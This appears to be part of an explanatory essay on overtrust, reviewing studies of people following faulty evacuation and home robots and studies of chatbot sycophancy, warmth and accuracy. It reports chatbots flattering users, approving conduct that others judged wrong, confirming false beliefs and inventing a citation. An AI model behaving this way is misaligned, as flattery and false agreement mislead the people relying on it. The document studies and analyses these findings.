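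The explanatory apology for the invented citation also shows that an honest account of a mistake can be a reason to trust a system less. The chatbot said that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them as it goes, then offered Alice another citation. She thanked the chatbot without checking the new citation. It was real, but nothing in the apology gave her a reason to think so.

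## Why people followed a faulty robot in a staged fire

Most players in the simulated office stopped following the robot after its detour, so an apology could persuade them to follow it again. When the same research group staged a fire in a real building, people followed the robot whether or not it had just led them the wrong way.

### Smoke in the hallway

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment, and Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. Researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, and asked each to follow a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which led each volunteer to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Nobody told them to expect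 an emergency.

The main experiment had 26 participants. For 13 of them, the robot went straight to the conference room. For the other 13, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

While each participant was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its arms pointed towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant could go that way or leave by the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

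All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 it had earlier guided badly. Thirteen is a small group, but if the true rate of following were 24%, as it was after a detour in the simulated office, all 13 would follow the robot only about once in 100 million attempts.

The figure "all 26" may leave some people out, however. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, but that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and two others stayed in the room. By that count, 26 of 28 people followed the robot, including everyone who left the room.

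The robot was also pointing to a real exit, so following it wasn't necessarily a mistake. In the main experiment, people relied on the robot equally after good and bad guidance, which is poor calibration if its earlier performance was a fair guide to what it would do in a fire. The evidence that people accepted plainly wrong directions comes from the smaller tests that followed.

### A broken robot and a dark room

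The researchers tried three more conditions on the remaining 16 people. The slides for Wagner's talk *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* list them as a broken robot (five participants), an immobilised robot (five) and incorrect guidance (six). Several people saw the robot stop moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room during the emergency, with no visible exit and furniture in the way.

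In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette gave totals for all 42 participants. The last row of this table is those totals minus the main experiment's figures.

| | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the room (13 people) | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong room and circling (13 people) | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| The three further conditions (16 people) | 11 | 2 | 3 |

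Wagner, Robinette and Howard later reported in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018) that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, one more than these totals imply.

The totals don't show how many people followed the robot in each of the three conditions. But of the six people the robot directed to the dark room, a majority, meaning at least four, did not leave the way they had come in. At most two of those could have been waiting, so at least two headed for the dark room. This is clear overreliance, although the number is tiny. According to Georgia Tech, participants began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

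### What happened on screen

The researchers had expected people to stop following the faulty robot because online participants had done so. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to escape from two virtual mazes, choosing before each one whether to use a guide robot. When the robot guided them badly in the first maze, self-reported trust fell by 53%. Their choices mostly matched the trust they reported (a correlation of 0.745).

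How people responded to bad guidance depended on what was at stake. Wagner and colleagues report that bad guidance cut the number of people choosing the robot by 30% when they were playing for a $1 bonus, and by 50% when their character had to get out in time to survive. Some of those playing for money no longer trusted the robot but kept using it because they thought it was better than no guide.

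These experiments may exaggerate how readily people give up on a bad guide, because the researchers chose failures that people would notice. They dropped two other kinds of failure after pilot studies. Some participants had followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except near the exit, and others hadn't understood that a robot stuck against a wall had failed.

A later simulation also weakens the contrast with the real building. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes an online evacuation in which the robot either led people all the way to an exit or directed them to the next robot along the route. Some players also saw a crowd running the other way.

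| Share who followed | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot leads, earlier mistake | 60% | under 12% |
| Robots direct, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots direct, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

In on-screen tests, most people with no crowd to copy followed a robot that led them, even after it had made a mistake. Participants in the staged fire had no crowd to copy either, which may be partly why they followed the robot. But that robot pointed the way, and few people in the on-screen tests followed robots that pointed.

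Physical presence may explain some of the remaining gap. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the same instruction over video.

Another difference is that the robot in the online office simulation, as Wagner and colleagues describe it, asked people whether they would like it to guide them out, while the real robot only pointed. Asking permission reminds people that they have a choice, and some of the participants in the building may not have realised they had one.

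### Authority, or a reasonable guess

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. Its label stated its purpose, and its lights and arms gave a clear instruction when people needed one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes their concern that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after seeing it make mistakes. On this explanation, people assumed from the start that the robot was competent, much as they start out relying heavily on chatbots.

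The experiment did not test the same robot without its label, or a sign in place of the robot. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. One of his readers bet that an electronic sign flashing "THIS WAY" would have worked just as well. If so, the experiment shows how people respond to emergency equipment in general rather than to robots in particular.

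Other readers thought that participants had behaved sensibly. An emergency guide robot's main job isn't finding a meeting room, so participants might have forgiven it for doing that badly. Those who had heard that the robot was broken might have assumed that the experimenter had since repaired it. Wagner and colleagues respond to the general view by noting that most participants reported recognising the robot's early mistake and followed it anyway. This doesn't settle whether they behaved sensibly, because they could have noticed the mistake and still thought it irrelevant to the fire.

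The position of the smoke is a more serious problem. It filled the hallway participants had arrived through, so going back meant walking through it, and people learn to move away from smoke. Wagner notes that evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, so the robot probably still changed where at least some people went. But no group faced the alarm without a robot, so we can't tell how many would have chosen the back exit on their own.

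### Stress and disbelief

Stress could have narrowed people's attention. Few participants noticed the exit sign, and many focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that adrenaline makes evacuees fix on the most obvious route. If people never considered an alternative, they weren't judging the robot's competence, and "trust" may be the wrong word for what they did. Ullrich and colleagues propose instead that people in danger shift responsibility for their safety onto the robot.

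Both explanations are most plausible if people were frightened, and many apparently weren't. Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, and some said they had seen and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Their confusion scores did change noticeably. Confusion may be enough to explain why they followed the robot, since a brightly lit robot in a smoky hallway is hard to ignore even for someone who is calm.

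People who thought the fire was fake saw no risk in following the robot. Several participants dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and the two who stayed in the room may have done the same. But those who found the emergency realistic followed the robot too. Online players also knew they were safe, yet most of them abandoned the robot after a detour. Disbelief therefore doesn't explain why people chose to follow a bad guide, though it can explain why they didn't mind doing so.

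### Finishing the experiment and being polite

Participants may have followed the robot because they wanted to complete the experiment. The researchers had told them the study was testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room, and they had already followed it once on instruction. When they found it waiting outside the door, they may have thought that following it again was the next part of the task. This would also explain why its earlier mistakes made no difference, because a volunteer who thinks the job is to follow the robot will do so even if it guides badly. The researchers raised this possibility, and it is the hardest of the explanations to rule out.

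The researchers also suggested that participants may have followed the robot to be polite. Someone who thinks it rude to walk away from a robot can follow it without believing that it knows the way. The experiment offers no direct evidence for or against this. Outside the laboratory, people seem able to ignore a robot, since most of those who were alone when they met Booth's plain robot left it outside the dormitory.

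Participants' own answers don't show which of these explanations is right. Afterwards, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues think people inferred that trust from having just followed it. If so, the answers aren't independent evidence of what participants believed about the robot's competence.

The experiment shows that people can rely on a robot even after getting good reasons to doubt it, but it provides no evidence that courtesy contributes to this. The researchers varied how well the robot guided people and whether it broke down. They never varied its politeness, so none of the explanations involves its manners. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so a more courteous one couldn't have persuaded anyone else.

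### Later evacuations

A larger study makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during experiments with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed its guidance. (No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the researchers probably left a few people out.)

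This study compared individuals with groups, and one robot with several. The overall figure doesn't show overreliance, because it is reasonable to follow an emergency robot that has given no cause for doubt. The robot's offer is the closest thing to a permission request in any of these physical evacuations. The offer clearly didn't deter many people, but the study can't show whether it made them more willing to follow than a plain instruction would have.

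In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues designed a virtual-reality experiment to address the worry that participants follow a robot because they think they have to. The robot first encourages people to explore a building freely and tells them they may leave by any exit. In a second building, it makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated shooting begins. It then gives a series of bad recommendations and finally tries to lead people past nearby exits towards the shooter. In a comparison group, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice. The staged fire had no such comparison group, and participants were not told they could leave by any exit.

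Two other evacuation studies did vary how a robot treated people. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in an online simulation were more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd if it explained itself. This is some evidence that courtesy can increase reliance in an emergency, although an explanation may also give people a real reason to change direction. Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023) compared a robot that nudged people along with one that waited for them. Nudging worked better the first time people went through the evacuation, and they preferred it, but by the second time there was no difference. A patient robot may be less helpful to people who don't know what to do.

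Researchers disagree about what evacuation robots should do in light of these results. Wagner recommends making them authoritative, with emergency lights and forceful gestures, because many people ignore alarms and stay where they are. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites the risk of people following a malfunctioning robot into danger as a reason for robots to keep out of the way instead of guiding anyone. A more authoritative robot would get more people out of a burning building, but it would also lead more of them into danger if it made a mistake.

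### Odd requests from a faulty home robot

People also go along with faulty robots when there is no emergency. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily, then made odd requests, such as asking people to pour orange juice into a plant pot. People who had seen the faulty version rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but the faults made little difference to whether they did what it asked.

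Stress from a fire can't explain this result, because this experiment didn't involve one. People may have wanted to complete the experiment, or they may have been polite, since refusing a robot's request in its own home may feel awkward. As in the staged fire, the researchers varied the robot's competence but not its manners, and the robot made its requests to everyone. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the faults had made people more cautious.

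## Flattery and agreement in chatbots

Unlike the experiments on faulty robots, studies of flattering chatbots vary the chatbot's manners, but they often also change the content of its answers and call the combination sycophancy.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they plan to resign by email tonight and asks what it thinks. It could use a warm tone ("That sounds like an exhausting week"), praise the user ("You've clearly thought hard about this") or agree ("Yes, send it"). Tone and praise can accompany any advice, including advice to wait. Agreement is the advice. If the chatbot would have told a more hesitant user to wait, it has changed its answer to suit the person asking. (Praise can also be content. When someone asks for an opinion on their essay, undeserved praise is a wrong answer.)

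Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" for all of these. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts reliably counted flattery as sycophancy, but not a softened tone. The choice of definition can reverse a result. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on one that tests responses to people seeking personal advice. Ye and colleagues also describe work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that agreement and praise have separate representations inside language models, so researchers can increase or reduce one without changing the other.

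### How often chatbots agree

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, 11 language models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They chose only posts where the vote had gone against the writer, and the models still approved of the writer's actions 51% of the time.

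The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design, and the average of 48 and 51 is about 49. If the figure is a gap in points, the models approved of about 87% of actions in the general requests. The Reddit test also detects only approval of bad conduct. A model that condemned every writer would have scored perfectly, so the 51% doesn't show how well the models told bad conduct from good.

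Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people in a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argued that popular online comments and expert replies may not capture real social interactions, in which people are sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, by Cheng and colleagues, accepted that no single comparison is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. Cheng and colleagues had used the judgements of outsiders with no stake in the conflict, and their findings held when they used paid online workers instead. Strangers seem a fair standard, because someone who asks a chatbot who was in the wrong often wants an outsider's opinion, though friends might have sided with the writer more often.

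### What agreement did to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person who posted to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or critical chatbot.

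Approval made people feel more in the right, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Both effects were smallest for real conflicts. In letters to the other person, 50% of people who received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism.

People also trusted the approving chatbot more. They rated its capability 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and said they were more likely to use it again. If the Reddit votes were right, participants in the imagined conflicts rated the chatbot with the worse answer as more capable. This is stronger evidence of poor calibration than a higher rating usually provides, because trust was higher where quality was lower. The same argument doesn't apply to the real conflicts, because the researchers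 had no independent judgement of who was in the wrong.

No group received a neutral reply, because the researchers found that people often read neutrality as approval. The results therefore can't show whether agreement raised trust or criticism lowered it. The participants were also all based in the United States, and one of the researchers consulted for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily* wanted the experiments repeated with more varied groups.

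The first experiment also varied tone, with some of the approving and critical replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and warmth alone didn't significantly raise trust.

Agreeing raised moral trust in the chatbot by an estimated 0.61 points, but a warm tone reduced that gain by 0.57. If the first figure refers to neutral replies, as seems likely, the chatbot gained almost no extra moral trust by agreeing warmly. The estimated reduction is imprecise, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The rise in trust came from the content of the reply, and nothing in this experiment suggests that a friendly manner was responsible.

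In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the same approving replies came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed human more than the AI, but the replies influenced their judgement about equally in both cases.

### When people notice the flattery

Two other experiments found that flattery can reduce trust in a chatbot. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either adopted the participant's view or kept presenting both sides, and it was either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed.

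| Perceived authenticity (1–7) | Adopted the user's view | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Twenty-six people who got the complimentary version that agreed with them were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Someone who got the neutral version that agreed thought it did so because they were "making good points".

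Sun and Wang's abstract reports that praise combined with agreement reduced trust, while agreement in a neutral tone increased it. The evidence is indirect, because they found this pattern in authenticity ratings and then estimated how authenticity would affect trust. They also found that agreement made people less defensive and that compliments made the chatbot seem more like a person, both of which were associated with higher trust in its competence. These effects could offset the loss of trust from lower authenticity, so the chatbot that combined praise with agreement may not have been trusted less overall.

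The authenticity result is also fragile. The interaction between praise and agreement was significant (p = 0.033), but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that neither difference in the table would be significant by itself. Participants saw little difference in how complimentary the two styles were, rating them 4.97 and 4.81 out of 7. The complimentary version was also warmer and more informal, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of praise from that of tone.

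*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) measured how a hundred people used a chatbot when answering three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave a first answer to each question, then a final answer after a chance to consult the chatbot. They had to use it for the first question but could ignore it for the other two. Half had ordinary ChatGPT and half had a version designed to agree with whatever they said.

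Of the 50 people given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the version that agreed with users. Trust ratings rose for ordinary ChatGPT and fell for the agreeing version. This trust was roughly well calibrated, since a chatbot that repeats your guess is a poor source of facts.

But the agreeing chatbot's manner was so exaggerated that, as Carro acknowledges, people may have reacted to its tone rather than its answers. Carro also excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some because the agreeing chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Because the chatbot echoed people's own answers, a person could give the same answer whether they followed it or ignored it.

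### Why the results conflict

The tasks were different. Carro's participants wanted facts, so they had an obvious reason to give up on a chatbot that only repeated their guesses, but people who ask about a conflict or an opinion can take the chatbot's agreement as an honest judgment.

The sycophancy in Cheng's experiments was also harder to detect. Carro's chatbot made its agreement obvious, and in Sun and Wang's experiment the compliments seem to have revealed the sycophancy. According to Stanford University (2026), the models in Cheng's experiments rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. Participants rated the approving and critical chatbots as equally objective. In the second experiment, approval influenced people more when they thought the reply was objective.

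Seeing the correct answers probably explains less. Carro showed them to half of each group after each question. Of the 29 people who followed the agreeing chatbot throughout, 16 never saw the answers and 13 did. Each half had only about 25 people, so that difference could easily be chance. Fifteen of those 16 said afterwards that the chatbot was unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 blamed its habit of agreeing with them. They had noticed the problem without seeing the answers and used the chatbot anyway, so they relied on it without trusting it. However, ratings of trust fell significantly only among people who saw the answers.

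The experiments also compared the agreeing chatbot with different alternatives: an accurate chatbot in Carro's study, a balanced one in Sun and Wang's, and a critic in Cheng's. People could easily trust an agreeing chatbot more than a critic but less than an accurate chatbot.

If the conflict exists mainly because some sycophancy is easier to detect, user complaints will mostly remove the obvious kind, which is less dangerous. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after finding that the model had become too flattering. Users are less likely to complain about a chatbot that agrees with them in a measured tone.

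### A warm tone with the same content

Two experiments from 2026 varied a chatbot's manner while keeping the content of its answers the same. The first, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each person used either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could check its answers online.

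People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. This is some of the most direct evidence that a courtesy can cause overreliance, and it fits the affective route, in which people trust what they find pleasant. People still overrelied on the chatbot when they had internet access. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes to chatbots; some always checked and others never did.

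*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), by the same researchers, found something different. It asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then gave everyone the same arguments against the experts. The warm version of the assistant added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question".

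Warmth made the assistant less persuasive, judging by how much people's confidence in the experts changed, but it made no detectable difference to their decisions. Most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Warmth did not have the same effect on persuasiveness when the assistant also tailored its explanations to the person's job or hobbies.

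The second experiment can't show overreliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer. It also combined a warm tone with praise, and emojis may have seemed out of place in a discussion of flood risk. A warm tone may help a chatbot most when people are unsure of a fact and have no arguments to assess. That would need a separate test, since the two experiments differed in many other ways.

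### Agreement without a false statement

A chatbot that agrees with people can mislead them even if everything it tells them is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains this with a puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule. Many guess "even numbers that go up by two", but the rule is "any three even numbers".

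Suppose, to simplify, that ten sets of numbers fit the narrow rule someone has guessed and 100 fit the broader, actual rule, including those ten. The person thinks the two rules are equally likely, asks a chatbot for another example and gets 8, 10, 12. If the chatbot had picked at random from sets that fit the rule, this set would be ten times as likely under the narrow rule (1 in 10) as under the broad one (1 in 100). The person should therefore become 91% sure of the narrow rule, and 99% sure after a second such example.

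But if the chatbot chose those examples to match the guess, they are no evidence for it. A random choice from the sets that fit the actual rule would have contradicted the guess nine times out of ten. The person's only mistake is not realising how the chatbot chose its examples. Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result, in which each user becomes surer of their guess but users as a group get no closer to the truth.

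They tested the idea with 557 people. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence in the guess and received a new example from a chatbot. In the scripted conditions, every example fitted the actual rule.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
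| Praised and validated the user | 11.8% | – |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave random examples of the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

(The paper plots the change in confidence for the praising chatbot without giving a number.)

Ordinary GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used ordinary GPT-5.1. However, discovery rates didn't differ statistically significantly between confirming and contradicting examples, and people with random examples were more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating. Confidence rose only slightly with ordinary GPT-5.1, and most of the contrast in confidence comes from people who rightly lost confidence when an example proved them wrong.

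The praising chatbot is the most useful comparison for the question of courtesy. It was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct, but not told which examples to give. People who used it found the rule at least as often as those who used ordinary GPT-5.1, so praise doesn't appear to have added to the harm, and the choice of examples seems to matter more.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about opinions. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, and made people more certain of them, by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

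These experiments also show that the usual measure of overreliance, how often people accept wrong outputs, can miss a problem. A chatbot that gives only true examples would show no overreliance by this measure, even though its users end up confident in a false rule. Confidence in one's own guess isn't the same as trust in the chatbot, but someone who feels sure has little reason to check either the guess or the chatbot.

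Agreement doesn't always have this effect. Human Progress reprints the abstract of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings with advice from an AI. The AI flattered them and gave more reasons for the option they already favoured, yet on average its advice moved them away from that option. Perhaps even a biased list of considerations included some that people hadn't thought of. That couldn't happen in the simple puzzle, because an example that fits a person's guess gives them no reason to change their mind.

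### When warmth training reduces accuracy

Training a chatbot to sound friendlier can also affect its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

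Warmth training increased error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average. When the user's message contained a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points. In one example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells them they're right.

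To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored 8.6 points lower on one test. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

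Tone and agreement can therefore be separated in principle, but training can link them, possibly because people often soften the truth to be kind and a model that learns to write like a kind person may learn to do the same. The training replies also included validating language along with empathy and informality, so they didn't isolate tone completely.

Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than retraining it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer reduces accuracy, and newer models with more elaborate training may avoid the problem.

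The study had no human users, so it doesn't show how warmth affects trust. But warmth training could cause overtrust even if users trusted the chatbot no more than before, because it makes the chatbot less accurate. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its users accept 80% of those, or 16. If warmth training adds 7.4 errors and users still accept 80% of wrong answers, they accept about 22. On Lee and See's graph, trust stays the same while capability falls, which moves users towards overtrust or deeper into it. If the warm tone also raised acceptance of wrong answers to 90%, users would accept about 25.
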